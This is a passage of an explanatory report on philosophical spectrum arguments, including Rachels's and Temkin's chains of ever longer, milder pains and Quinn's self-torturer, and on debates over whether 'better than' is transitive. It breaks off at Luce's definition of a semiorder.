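# Preferences over very long histories that hold at every step and reverse from end to end

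## What does it mean for a long chain of preferences to reverse?

Decision theory and value theory usually assume that rankings are transitive, meaning that if one alternative ranks above a second, and the second above a third, then the first ranks above the third. Since the 1980s, philosophers have built examples that challenge this assumption. In each example, someone considers a long series of possible lives and judges each life worse than the one before it, but judges the last life better than the first.

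The standard example comes from the philosopher Stuart Rachels. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, his doctoral dissertation, described twenty-six possibilities, each made up of one person's experiences:

| History | Duration | Pain | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | excruciating agony | |
| B | 100 years | slightly less intense than in A | worse than A |
| C | 10,000 years | slightly less intense than in B | worse than B |
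| D | 1 million years | slightly less intense than in C | worse than C |
| … | a hundred times longer at each step | slightly less intense at each step | worse than the one before |
| Y | 10⁴⁸ years | slightly less intense than in X | worse than X |
| Z | 10⁵⁰ years | slightly less intense than in Y | worse than Y, but better than A |

Rachels holds that making a pain slightly milder but a hundred times longer makes it worse overall. On this view, each of the twenty-five steps from history A to history Z is a change for the worse. Yet Rachels strongly prefers Z to A, which is a year of agony. Z lasts unimaginably longer than the universe has existed so far, but its pain at each moment is only slightly worse than being unconscious. He writes that thoughtful people who know suffering overwhelmingly agree, though he offers no survey. For anyone who doubts that twenty-five slight reductions could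 turn agony into so mild a pain, he suggests larger reductions or a chain of a hundred histories.

If "better than" is transitive, the first two steps make A better than C, the third makes A better than D, and after twenty-four such inferences A is better than Z. This conflicts with the claim that Z is not worse than A. The dissertation's argument against transitivity needs only that claim, though Rachels thinks the stronger claim, that Z is preferable to A, is well supported too. In the version that Rachels (1998) published as *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than*, Z is better than A, so the rankings form a cycle.

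### The terms

A *history* is a complete course of events over time, either one life or a whole world, that a person ranks as a single object. A, for example, is the year of agony together with whatever comes before and after it. A *chain* is a finite series of histories in which a person compares each one with its neighbours. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) makes all the lives in such a chain equally long and has the person spend the rest of each one unconscious, or in a state no better or worse than that, so that the lives differ only in their pain. A *preference* is someone's attitude towards two alternatives, as when Ann would rather have tea than coffee. *Betterness* is a relation between the alternatives themselves. For example, a week without toothache is better than the same week with it.

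The remaining terms describe the structure of a ranking.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preference, A ≻ B | The person ranks A above B | Ann would rather have one hour of toothache than two |
| Indifference, A ∼ B | The person ranks A and B level | Ann does not mind which of two identical aspirins she gets |
| Weak preference, A ≽ B | A ≻ B or A ∼ B | Ann finds the train at least as good as the bus |
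| Completeness | For any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Ann's preferences are incomplete if she cannot rank law against music and does not find them equal |
| Asymmetry | If A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A | If Ann prefers tea to coffee, she does not also prefer coffee to tea |
| Transitivity | If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C | Ann prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and tea to water |
| Cycle | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, and so on, until the last item ≻ A | Ann prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea |

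The same definitions apply to betterness, with "is better than" in place of ≻ and "is exactly as good as" in place of ∼. Asymmetry is harder to give up than transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences lists asymmetry, but not transitivity, among the properties that writers usually treat as part of the meaning of preference.

If preferences are asymmetric, every cycle violates transitivity. Transitivity can also fail without a cycle, since someone might rank A above B and B above C but rank A and C equally. A cycle is more serious because, as Voorhoeve (2013) points out in *Vaulting Intuition*, every member is worse than some other member, so a person who refuses to choose anything worse than an available alternative has nothing left to choose.

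This report calls betterness "intransitive" if it is not always transitive, meaning that in at least one trio of alternatives, the first is better than the second and the second is better than the third, but the first is not better than the third. Carlson explains in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that philosophers who call betterness intransitive mean only this. In the strict sense, a relation is intransitive if it *never* carries over. For example, if Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carol's, Ann is not Carol's mother. Nobody in this debate thinks betterness is intransitive in the strict sense.

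### Preferring and being better

A psychologist could check whether a particular person prefers Z to A, but whether Z *is* better than A is a question about value. Someone might have cyclical preferences over Rachels's chain by mistake, even if the histories themselves can be ranked consistently from best to worst.

Rachels treats careful preference as evidence of betterness. To compare two alternatives in terms of pleasure and pain, he recommends thinking hard about what the experiences in each would be like and judging the one you would rather have to be better. In an earlier article, *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, Voorhoeve writes that Rachels and Larry Temkin, the other main developer of such chains, start from preferences they regard as confident, reasonable and cyclical, and conclude that rationality does not forbid cycles. Voorhoeve tries to block the inference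 from preference to betterness by explaining the preferences psychologically. If he is right that people form them by an unreliable shortcut, their preferences really are cyclical but are weak evidence about value.

Rachels thinks that a rational person who faces all the members of a cycle at once will not always prefer what is better. So one can believe in cycles of betterness and still deny that a rational person would have cyclical preferences when choosing.

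### Shorter pains, pleasures and populations

The durations don't have to grow by a factor of a hundred. Nebel's version doubles the duration at each step, and after twenty-five doublings the last life contains about 33.5 million years of something like a hangnail or a fading mosquito bite. Rachels put more weight on a chain that fits into a single day. It begins with five minutes of agonizing migraine, continues with ten minutes of a slightly less bad headache, and after eight steps reaches a day-long headache only slightly worse than unconsciousness. He stipulates that the sufferer spends the rest of the day unconscious, or no better off than that, so that nobody prefers the short headache just to get back to normal life. Most of the migraine sufferers he had talked to preferred the day-long mild headache to the five minutes of migraine.

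Rachels picks three headaches from this chain that he thinks form a cycle by themselves: five minutes of agony, forty minutes of a headache not nearly as bad, and six hours of one much milder again. He judges the forty minutes worse than the five and the six hours worse than the forty minutes, but the five minutes of agony worse than the six hours. He admits that he states this dogmatically and is unsure exactly where in the series the judgement reverses. Still, anyone who shares the three judgements has a cycle without imagining a lifespan longer than a day.

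The mirror case replaces pain with pleasure. A is a year of ecstasy, B is a hundred years of slightly less intense pleasure, and Z is 10⁵⁰ years of experience barely better at each moment than unconsciousness. Rachels describes Z as a life of muzak and potatoes, borrowing the image from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Each step from A to Z is an improvement, yet Z does not seem better than A. Parfit had compared a "Century of Ecstasy" with a "Drab Eternity" and preferred the century.

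In the world-history version, numbers of people take the place of years. Kraut's review of Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* retells a chain about depression. In the first world, ten people are very seriously depressed, on average six days a week. In the next, fifty people are slightly less depressed, for five days a week, which seems worse overall. If fifty people are too few to make it worse, the number can be raised to a thousand or two thousand. The numbers keep growing as the illness eases, until an enormous population feels "pretty down" once a month. That last world seems better than the first. Voorhoeve gives a version with benefits, which starts with curing one young person of a terminal illness, moves on to curing a larger number of people of quadriplegia, and ends with relieving a vast number of a headache.

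Unlike the single-life chains, these cases also require a judgement about how to weigh one person's suffering against another's, and it is not clear how many people make the judgements that reverse the chain. Temkin presents those judgements as common-sense morality. Voorhoeve replies that, in the only relevant study he knows of, a minority of respondents accepted both that suffering can sometimes be added up across people, which supports the steps, and that this adding-up has limits, which support the endpoint judgement.

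### Where the problem came from

Writers debated the endpoint judgement before the chain argument appeared. Edmund Gurney, a Victorian writer on psychology, held in *Tertium Quid* (1887) that torture is incommensurable with moderate pain, so that any amount of torture is worse than any amount of moderate pain. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick replied that even very cautious people do not act as if they would accept the greatest conceivable amount of moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony. In the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927), John McTaggart rejected Gurney's kind of view. He concluded that an oyster-like life with only a slight surplus of pleasure would, if it lasted long enough, be worth more than a long and splendid one.

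Carlson notes that a 1936 article by the economist Roy Harrod contains an example with roughly the structure of Rachels's chain, though Harrod did not infer from it that betterness is not transitive. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) later made trade-offs between quality and quantity a central problem of population ethics. One of its puzzles, the Mere Addition Paradox, starts with a flourishing population and adds people whose lives are worth living but much less good, which does not seem to make things worse. Giving everyone the same welfare, slightly above the enlarged population's average, then seems an improvement, yet the resulting world seems worse than the original. Parfit did not attribute the paradox to transitivity, but Temkin (1987), in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, argued that Parfit's own assumptions had a radical consequence for the notion of "better than".

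In 1990, Warren Quinn introduced a related series into decision theory with his self-torturer, who accepts tiny increases in pain for money. Nebel dates Rachels's first examples to 1993. Temkin took up the idea in a 1996 article and credited Rachels with the original. Temkin's chain runs from two years of torture, through four years of torture almost as bad, down to a lifelong hangnail. Rachels published his own article in 1998, and Temkin collected and revised more than two decades of his work on the subject in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). Asgeirsson discusses Quinn's series alongside Temkin's in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*.

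### Three possible responses

The twenty-five adjacent judgements, the endpoint judgement and transitivity cannot all be true. Calling A and Z equally good, or impossible to compare, does not remove the conflict, because the adjacent judgements and transitivity imply that A is better than Z. The three possible responses are to reject at least one adjacent judgement, reject the endpoint judgement, or reject transitivity.

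1. *Reject an adjacent step.* Somewhere in the chain, on this view, a slightly milder pain that lasts a hundred times longer is not worse. Rachels grants that this is tempting near the bottom, where the pains are mild, but not near the top. He replies that even the pain in Z is worse than unconsciousness, and that cutting the duration of any such pain by 99 per cent would be worth a slight increase in intensity. Someone who finds two neighbours incomparable also takes this route, since she denies that the later one is worse.

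2. *Reject the endpoint judgement.* Z would then be worse than A, however it strikes us. Rachels gives an argument for this view before turning it down. Suppose that a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, and that a long pain is exactly as bad as its three-second parts added together. A year contains about ten million such parts (Rachels has ten billion, a slip that does not affect the argument), so 10¹³ years of mild pain are already worse than a year of agony, and Z is far longer than that. Rachels keeps a version of the second premise and denies the first. He concedes, however, that he cannot settle the first by intuition, so his denial of it leans on the very endpoint judgement in dispute.

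3. *Give up transitivity.* All twenty-six judgements stand, and "better than" does not always carry over. Rachels accepts this. He thinks that the evidence for transitivity is only inductive, a long record of cases that fit it, and that strong counterexamples can outweigh such a record. Temkin, as Kraut reads him, goes less far and insists only that *some* deeply held principle must go. Nebel keeps transitivity and is not certain which of the other two judgements he would reject. For preferences, the corresponding view is that a person may hold all twenty-six without being irrational.

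## Which assumptions together force a reversal?

The twenty-five adjacent judgements in Rachels's chain all rest on the premise that a slight reduction in a pain does not make up for an enormous increase in its length. Anyone who accepts this trade-off premise in general does not need to judge each step separately. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, states the premise precisely enough for a proof. His chain runs from torture to a hangnail, and he shows that four claims about it cannot all be true.

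| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Finite Spectrum | Finitely many pain intensities, X₁ to Xₖ, lead from torture (X₁) down to a hangnail (Xₖ), and each is only slightly lower than the one before |
| Tradeoffs | Suppose intensity Y is slightly lower than intensity X. Then however many years n someone spends at X, some number of years m at Y would be worse |
| Transitivity | If B is worse than A, and C is worse than B, then C is worse than A |
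| No Hangnails for Torture | However long a hangnail lasts, it is not worse than two years of torture |

Pummer calls a difference slight if a person can only just perceive it and it is no bigger than the difference between no pain and a hangnail. The exact size does not matter for the proof, as long as "slight" means the same in Finite Spectrum as in Tradeoffs. Pummer also stipulates that the lives contain nothing else good or bad, so only the pains need comparing.

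The proof goes as follows.

1. Begin with two years at X₁. Since X₂ is slightly lower, Tradeoffs guarantees that some number of years at X₂ is worse. Call that number n₂.
2. X₃ is slightly lower than X₂, so by Tradeoffs some number of years n₃ at X₃ is worse than n₂ years at X₂.
3. Repeat this until the chain reaches Xₖ. Because of Finite Spectrum, it gets there after k − 1 applications of Tradeoffs. The last history is nₖ years of a hangnail.
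4. By Transitivity, n₃ years at X₃ are worse than two years at X₁. Applying Transitivity again for each later history gives the result that nₖ years of a hangnail are worse than two years of torture.
5. This contradicts No Hangnails for Torture.

The proof chooses the durations one after another, so it does not matter how fast they grow. Temkin allowed three, five or ten times the duration for readers who found a doubling at each step too little, and Tradeoffs allows any increase. Anyone who denies Tradeoffs must hold that some pain is so bad that no duration of a slightly milder pain would be worse, which Pummer finds very implausible.

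No Hangnails for Torture is a comparatively modest claim, since it is compatible with a million years of a hangnail being worse than one second of torture. Like the weaker of Rachels's two endpoint claims, it implies only that the last history is not worse than the first. That is enough to conflict with transitivity but not to produce a cycle. Pummer notes that adding completeness would strengthen it to weak superiority, the claim that enough torture is worse than any amount of hangnail.

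### Every reversal contains a failure among three histories

If a preference holds at every step of a chain of histories but reverses from end to end, the preferences among some three of those histories violate transitivity. This is true whether the chain has twenty-six histories or a thousand.

Let the chain be H₁, H₂, …, Hₖ. Each history is worse than the one before, but Hₖ is not worse than H₁. Now compare every later history directly with H₁. H₂ is worse than H₁, because that comparison is an adjacent step. Hₖ is not. So there must be a last history in the chain that is worse than H₁. Call it Hᵣ. It is not the end of the chain, so it has a successor, Hᵣ₊₁. Three things are then true:

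- Hᵣ is worse than H₁.
- Hᵣ₊₁ is worse than Hᵣ, because that is an adjacent step.
- Hᵣ₊₁ is not worse than H₁, because Hᵣ was the last history that is.

Transitivity rules this combination out. The same proof works for preferences, with "Ann prefers H₁ to Hᵣ" in place of "Hᵣ is worse than H₁".

Rachels's three headaches are an example of such a trio, except that the forty-minute and six-hour headaches are not neighbours in his chain. The proof does not identify Hᵣ, so Rachels can be certain that the judgement changes somewhere in his series but unsure where. The proof assumes that each history either is or is not worse than H₁, which someone who thinks "worse than" is vague may question.

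The three histories form a cycle if Hᵣ₊₁ is better than H₁. If those two are equally good or incomparable, transitivity still fails, but the three histories do not form a cycle. For example, suppose that H₂ is worse than H₁, H₃ is incomparable with H₁, and H₄ is better than H₁. The four histories form a cycle, but H₁, H₂ and H₃ do not. If preferences were complete and had no ties, every long cycle would contain a cycle of three.

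So the length of the chain adds nothing to the logical conflict. It only makes each step small enough to be convincing. Even with just the trio, a believer in the reversal has to accept that Hᵣ is worse than the year of agony, and that a change that makes Hᵣ worse turns it into something that is not worse than the year of agony.

### The comparison with Zeno's paradox

Rachels and Temkin stated the trade-off premise less carefully than Pummer. In the wording that Carlson discusses, any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, reply that preferences can satisfy Rachels's and Temkin's assumptions and still be transitive. They consider the argument for intransitivity a version of Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise.

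In Zeno's paradox, Achilles chases a tortoise that has a head start. Whenever he reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved on a little, so he has another stretch to run. Because there is no last stretch, Zeno concludes that Achilles never catches up. But each stretch is shorter than the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into a short distance. Similarly, a pain can keep getting milder without ever becoming as mild as a hangnail, if the reductions keep shrinking. The pain argument involves the related mistake of assuming that the pain must eventually become that mild.

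Carlson gives a formula for such a sequence. If extreme pain is 100 and a very mild discomfort is 10, each intensity is 10 plus 100 divided by 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, which gives 60, 43.3, 35, 30 and so on. The 999th member is 10.1, and no member reaches 10. The early drops here are large, but a sequence can also start with small ones. The intensities 100, 99, 98.5, 98.25 and so on, where each drop is half the previous one, never reach 98.

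Whether a chain can get stuck in this way depends on how we read "a little less intense". Carlson distinguishes two readings, which differ only in the order of "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). In the table, (i, t) stands for a pain of intensity i lasting t years.

| Reading | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking-step | For every pain, however intense and long, there is some small reduction that enough extra time would outweigh | ∀i ∀t ∃ε ∃m: (i − ε, m) is worse than (i, t) |
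| Fixed-step | There is one small reduction that enough extra time would outweigh for every pain, however intense and long | ∃ε ∀i ∀t ∃m: (i − ε, m) is worse than (i, t) |

On the shrinking-step reading, the reduction ε may depend on how intense the pain is and how long it has already lasted. On the fixed-step reading, the same ε must work for every intensity and duration, as long as there is that much pain left to remove. The first is like saying that every door has a key that opens it, and the second is like saying that one key opens every door. The fixed-step reading implies the shrinking-step reading, but not vice versa.

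Pummer's Tradeoffs is a fixed-step premise because he holds the size of a slight difference constant, so the Zeno objection does not apply to his proof. He warns against confusing Tradeoffs with Continuity, the weaker claim that for every pain there is *some* less intense pain that would be worse if it lasted long enough. He agrees that Continuity, Finite Spectrum and transitivity do not imply that a hangnail could be worse than torture.

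### A formula on which the chain gets stuck

A simple formula makes the gap between the readings concrete. Suppose that the badness of a pain of intensity i lasting t years is

badness = i · t / (1 + t)

and that one history is worse than another exactly when its badness is higher. Extra time always makes a pain worse, but the total never quite reaches i. A pain of intensity 100 has badness 50 after one year, about 91 after ten years and about 99 after a hundred.

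Now start with one year at intensity 100, and at each step lower the intensity by 1 and double the time.

| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50.0 |
| 99 | 2 | 66.0 |
| 98 | 4 | 78.4 |
| 97 | 8 | 86.2 |
| 96 | 16 | 90.4 |
| 95 | 32 | 92.1 |
| 94 | 64 | 92.6 |
| 93 | 128 | 92.3 |
| 92 | 256 | 91.6 |

The first six steps are changes for the worse, but the seventh, from 64 years at intensity 94 to 128 years at 93, is a slight improvement. A defender of the trade-off premise can correctly reply that 128 years was too short, since 208 years at 93 would be worse than 64 years at 94. No duration at intensity 92 would be long enough, however, because the badness of a pain at 92 always stays below 92, while 64 years at 94 have a badness of almost 92.6.

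The badness of a pain of intensity i lasting t years falls short of i by i / (1 + t). Extra time can outweigh a reduction in intensity if and only if the reduction is smaller than this shortfall. After one year at intensity 100, the shortfall is 50. After 64 years at 94, it is about 1.4, so extra time can outweigh a reduction of 1 but not of 2. After 208 years at 93, it is about 0.44, so extra time cannot outweigh a reduction of 1.

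This formula makes all four assumptions true, so they cannot contradict one another. The shrinking-step reading holds because the shortfall is never zero, so every pain can be reduced by an amount small enough for added time to outweigh. Transitivity holds because the formula ranks histories by a single number. The endpoint judgement holds because a hangnail of intensity 1 never reaches a badness of 1, however long it lasts, while a year of torture has a badness of 50 and two years about 67. Finite Spectrum holds because the whole numbers from 100 to 1 lead from torture to the hangnail in 99 equal steps.

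Only the fixed-step reading fails. It fails for a reduction of 1 and for any smaller reduction, because the original pain can last so long that no duration of the milder pain would outweigh it. With a reduction of 0.01, for example, 9,999 years at intensity 100 has a badness of exactly 99.99, and a pain of intensity 99.99 never gets that bad, however long it lasts.

### Carlson's reply

Carlson accepts that the shrinking-step reading does not force a reversal, but he regards this as a technical flaw that Rachels and Temkin can repair. The simplest repair is to adopt the fixed-step reading. If the same reduction in intensity works at every point, the chain can go down in equal steps and get from agony to mild discomfort in finitely many of them. Carlson finds slight evidence that Temkin meant this reading, since Temkin describes the intensity as decreasing "slowly, but steadily". He adds that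 the fixed-step reading is logically stronger but, as far as he can see, just as plausible.

Carlson's other repair keeps the shrinking-step reading and adds the assumption that humans can distinguish only finitely many intensities. The chain can fail to get down to the hangnail only if there are infinitely many intensities for it to pass through, and Carlson thinks it implausible that humans can tell infinitely many apart. Each use of the trade-off premise leads to a lower intensity, so if there were only fifty distinguishable intensities, the chain would reach the lowest after at most forty-nine uses.

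This makes the argument valid, but it also makes the premise easier to reject. Suppose the formula above applies and only whole-number intensities exist. Then the next intensity below 93 is 92, and no duration at 92 is worse than 208 years at 93. The shrinking-step reading of the premise is therefore false, although it was true when reductions could be arbitrarily small.

Even if a sufferer can tell only a few levels of discomfort apart, there may still be infinitely many pains to compare. Voorhoeve and Binmore's *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2005) describes the settings of a pain machine by the chances of different levels of discomfort, such as an 18 per cent chance of slight discomfort at one setting and 19 per cent at the next. These chances can vary smoothly even when the levels themselves are few.

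### Broome's asymptote

In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, Broome (2025) gives the objection a more general form, which does not depend on a formula for badness. He writes about populations rather than pains, and mainly criticizes an argument of Parfit's. Parfit compares a large population whose members have very good lives to a much larger one whose members have slightly less good lives, and finds the larger one better. Repeating the comparison seems to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, that some vast number of lives barely worth living would be better than the original population.

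Broome plots populations on a graph, with the number of people along the bottom and their wellbeing up the side. Everyone in a given population has the same wellbeing. He marks the very good population as a point and draws the boundary of the region containing all better populations. The boundary slopes down to the right because extra people can make up for some loss of wellbeing. But it may flatten out towards an asymptote, a horizontal line that it approaches but never touches. If this line lies above the level of a life barely worth living, no number of such lives is better than the very good population.

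The same picture fits the pain formula, with years in place of people. One year at intensity 100 is exactly as bad as two years at 75, four years at 62.5 or forty-nine years at about 51. These points lie on a curve that flattens out towards 50. A chain that lengthens its pains just enough at each step can therefore descend by one-unit steps to 51, with every step a change for the worse, but it cannot reach 50. The doubling chain stopped at 94 because it had built up so much more badness by then. For 64 years at 94, the asymptote is about 92.6. Broome likewise points out that different starting populations can have different asymptotes, so the argument does not need one special level of wellbeing at which everything changes.

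He separates two premises that, in his view, Parfit does not clearly distinguish:

- *Substitution*: for every population with good enough lives, there is a better population whose members have lower wellbeing.
- *Sequential Substitution*: there is a finite sequence of populations that starts with the very good one and ends with lives barely worth living, and each member is better than the one before.

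Substitution is compatible with an asymptote, since the losses of wellbeing can shrink as the line gets closer. Sequential Substitution is incompatible with one if betterness is transitive, because a sequence that runs from top to bottom has to cross the line at some step. The population just before the crossing is better than the very good one, but the population just after it is not, however many people it contains. By transitivity, the later population cannot be better than its predecessor, so that step fails.

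Broome uses the name "Continuum Fallacy" for the assumption that a sequence of ever lower quantities must eventually reach any given lower quantity, and he thinks Temkin's 1996 article also commits it. He admits that a continuum of wellbeing might turn out to consist of separate units at the tiniest physical scale, and Substitution would then imply the Repugnant Conclusion. But the boundary could still fall almost to where the asymptote would have been and then run flat, and Substitution is false where the boundary is flat. The failure would appear only with far more people than could ever live. The same thing happened with the whole-number intensities above, though the units here are much smaller.

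Broome argues that a ranking does not fix any particular scale of value, and that one can choose a scale on which each extra person adds the same amount. This is his reply to the worry that the asymptote fails to count extra people or extra years at their full value. For example, we can replace each badness b in the pain formula with b / (100 − b). The order of the histories stays the same, but t years at intensity 100 now have a badness of exactly t, so every further year of agony adds as much as the first. Milder pains have a ceiling on this scale. At intensity 99 the badness never reaches 99, so pain at that intensity, however long it lasts, is not as bad as ninety-nine years at 100.

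The asymptote does not require a sudden jump in value either, because under the formula a tiny change in intensity makes only a tiny change in badness. According to Broome, the ranking can also be complete and perfectly sharp, so the explanation does not rely on vagueness or incomparability.

### Does intuition support the fixed step?

The dispute is now about whether there is good reason to believe the fixed-step reading, or to believe that a complete chain exists. Carlson finds the two readings equally plausible, but Broome gives little weight to this kind of impression. His Substitution corresponds to the shrinking-step reading. Sequential Substitution is appealing because of the thought that any slight reduction can be outweighed, with "slight" meaning the same throughout, which is a fixed-step claim. The two claims differ only in the order of their quantifiers, and Broome does not expect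 intuition to respond reliably to so subtle a difference. Someone drawn to the fixed-step claim may really be responding to the weaker, shrinking-step claim.

Broome shows how easily people make this mistake with another of Zeno's paradoxes. At every point in its flight, an arrow still has a small distance to go, so it seems that it can never reach the target. It would never arrive if the same small distance always remained, but the remaining distance shrinks to nothing as the arrow flies.

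He also notes that "slight" can be defined in two ways, each of which suits only one half of the argument. If a slight reduction is one of some fixed size, then finitely many of them lead from top to bottom, but extra numbers may not outweigh every one. If a slight reduction is defined as one small enough for extra numbers to outweigh, there may be no finite series of them that reaches the bottom. The fixed-step premise has to guarantee both that finitely many reductions reach the bottom and that extra numbers can outweigh each one.

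Broome's other reason for distrusting intuition applies less well to pain. He says many people doubt even Substitution, because they think adding people to the world is neither good nor bad. Few people would say that adding years to a headache is neither good nor bad.

On the general principles, Broome's case is stronger than Carlson's. Carlson's only argument for the fixed-step reading is that it appears just as plausible, and Broome can explain why it would appear so even if it were false. Temkin's best-known challenge does not help decide between the readings either. Voorhoeve quotes him asking whether a critic would really choose a pain of −596 for four years over one of −597 for two. Most people would not, but neither would someone who accepts the formula above, which gives the two-year pain a badness of 398 and the four-year pain a badness of about 477. If the intensity keeps falling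 by 1 and the time keeps doubling, the formula makes each of the first eight steps a change for the worse. The ninth, from 512 years at −589 to 1,024 years at −588, is the first change for the better. An intuition about two years and four years is no evidence about that ninth step.

But the case against transitivity can start from a particular chain instead of a general principle. Carlson points out that Rachels and Temkin can both argue this way, and Temkin does, finding it compelling that *some* sequence of this kind exists even if his general claims are open to question. Rachels's table gives a duration for every history, so one judgement in the chain is that 10,000 years of a terrible pain are worse than a hundred years of a slightly more intense one. That judgement contains no quantifiers to confuse, so Broome's explanation of the mistake does not apply, and a defender of the asymptote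 has to reject a specific comparison.

Suppose Rachels's first four histories have intensities 100, 96, 92 and 88. Under the formula, a hundred years at 96 have a badness of about 95, so no duration at 92 would be worse, and the chain breaks at its second step. Making time count for longer, for example by replacing 1 + t with 99 + t, delays the break. A year of agony then has a badness of exactly 1, which is just enough to keep it worse than any hangnail of intensity 1, however long it lasts. But 10,000 years at 92 have a badness of about 91, so no duration at 88 is worse, and the chain breaks at the third step. Replacing the 99 with anything larger would make some very long hangnail worse than the year of agony. Other formulas may do better, but in this family the endpoint judgement holds only if an early step fails, where the pains are still terrible and Rachels thinks the judgements are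 most secure.

Pummer describes a way to support the individual steps that makes the asymptote even harder to defend. The claim he considers is that there is a finite series of intensities, from torture to a hangnail, such that for any duration at one intensity, some duration at the next is worse. He finds this less compelling on its own than Finite Spectrum or Tradeoffs, but it can be supported by exchanging the years a few at a time. The argument starts with n years at one intensity. One per cent of them are replaced with a much longer time at the next intensity down, then another 1 per cent with a longer time still, until after a hundred exchanges none of the original years are left. If every exchange makes things worse, then by transitivity so does the whole move from the higher intensity to the lower.

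On the original formula, no duration at intensity 92 is worse than 208 years at 93. Someone who accepts this and transitivity must reject one of the hundred exchanges. In that exchange, sparing the sufferer about two years at 93 would have to make up for any number of additional years at 92.

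## Why does each small step look right?

It is hard to reject an exchange like that one, because each small step, on its own, clearly looks like a change for the worse. Philosophers have looked for a flaw in such comparisons in a simpler case than Rachels's, where the difference between one step and the next is too small to feel.

### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a portable medical device that sends an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. The current rises so little from one setting to the next that he feels no difference in comfort between neighbours, though he does feel a difference between settings that are far enough apart. He has agreed to these rules:

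- The dial starts at 0.
- At the start of each week he may try out and compare any settings he likes, and the dial then goes back to where it was.
- He may then stay put or advance the dial by one setting.
- Each advance earns him $10,000.
- He may never go back to a lower setting.

Quinn calls this man the self-torturer. Every week he seems to have a good reason to advance, since he feels no worse and gains $10,000. If he keeps going, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly hand back the money to return to 0. His preferences therefore form a cycle:

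1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2, …, 1,000 ≻ 999, but 0 ≻ 1,000

Each setting stands for a history, the rest of the man's life at that level of current with the money he has earned. Each step looks like an improvement, whereas each step in Rachels's chain looks like a change for the worse, but the structure is the same. Quinn adds that no experiment could identify a first setting that the man ranks below setting 0.

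Some everyday cases have the same structure. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, describes a smoker who plans to quit. However many cigarettes she has had, she would rather quit after one more than quit now, but would rather quit now than never. A dieter can feel the same way about one last bite.

### Can every step be imperceptible?

Each of Quinn's steps looks right because it seems to make no felt difference. Arntzenius and McCarthy argued in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong, and Voorhoeve and Binmore drew on their article to object to the idea that no step makes a felt difference. Voorhoeve and Binmore call the self-torturer Alice and have her write down how she feels at each setting, in words such as "no discomfort", "mild pain" or "great pain". Her nervous system fluctuates, so she may give different reports at the same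 setting on different occasions. Her notes therefore give a distribution for each setting, showing how often she gives each report. On their definition, two settings feel the same if their distributions are identical.

Now suppose that Alice goes through the settings in ascending order and that every setting feels the same as the one before. At 0 she always reports no discomfort. Setting 1 has the same distribution, so she always reports no discomfort there too. The same goes for setting 2, and so on up to 1,000, where she is supposed to be in excruciating pain. This is a contradiction, so at least one advance must change the distribution. Making the increments smaller does not help, because the argument does not depend on their size.

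Any change in current, however small, could alter what Alice reports, even if her perception is not unusually fine. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare her to a device that displays only whole kilovolts. If the voltage rises from 0 in tiny increments, most of them leave the display unchanged, but eventually one changes it from 0 to 1.

They illustrate what a typical step might involve with settings 10 and 11.

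| | Setting 10 | Setting 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Chance of no discomfort at a given time | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Chance of slight discomfort at a given time | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Alice now has to decide whether $10,000 is worth a slightly higher chance of slight discomfort at every moment from then on. She may well think so, but the step does have a downside. She could easily overlook it, because she would need about 12,000 reports at each setting before a difference of one percentage point was twice its standard error. At one report a minute, that would take more than eight days per setting.

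Two settings can also be indistinguishable in a weaker sense. Voorhoeve and Binmore suppose that Alice always reports either "great pain" or "very great pain". She reports "great pain" 51 per cent of the time when she jumps from 0 to 750, but only 49 per cent of the time when she jumps from 0 to 751. If she switches back and forth between 750 and 751, she gives each report half the time at both settings, so someone who compared only those two settings would find no difference. Alice's memory might also mislead her into thinking that the previous setting felt the same as the present one. People who find Quinn's description plausible may be imagining comparisons of these kinds, but such comparisons don't imply that she feels the same all the way up the dial.

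Chappell (2011), in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, similarly distinguishes experiences that a person cannot tell apart from experiences that really feel the same. He suggests that Alice could compare neighbours using a third setting. If 3 feels worse to her than 1, but 2 does not, she can infer that 3 is more painful than 2. Joe Rachiele objects in the comments that Quinn rules this out by making the increments so small that no third setting ever separates two neighbours. But that cannot be true of every pair. Alice cannot tell 0 from itself, so if no setting separates 0 from 1, she cannot tell 1 from 0. If no setting separates 1 from 2, she cannot tell 2 from 0 either. Repeating this step up to 1,000 implies that she cannot tell 1,000 from 0, which is false. The argument assumes that she either can or cannot tell any two settings apart, and anyone who thinks this is sometimes vague may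 reject that assumption.

The reply proves that some step adds pain, but not that avoiding the added pain is worth more than $10,000 to Alice. To show that, we must also assume that each increase in pain has a price and that the prices add up. Alice would give up $10 million to escape the pain at 1,000, so escaping it is worth more than that to her. Under this assumption, the average price of a step is more than $10,000, and at least one step is a bad deal. Alice can keep her cycle only if she compares the settings in a way that does not put a consistent price on pain.

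### Indifference with a threshold

The psychologist Duncan Luce had already developed a theory of preferences that ignore very small differences. In 1956 he introduced the *semiorder*, a ranking with a threshold. Each alternative has a value u, and a person prefers one alternative to another only if the difference in value is greater than some amount ε:

A ≻ B if and only if u(A) − u(B) > ε

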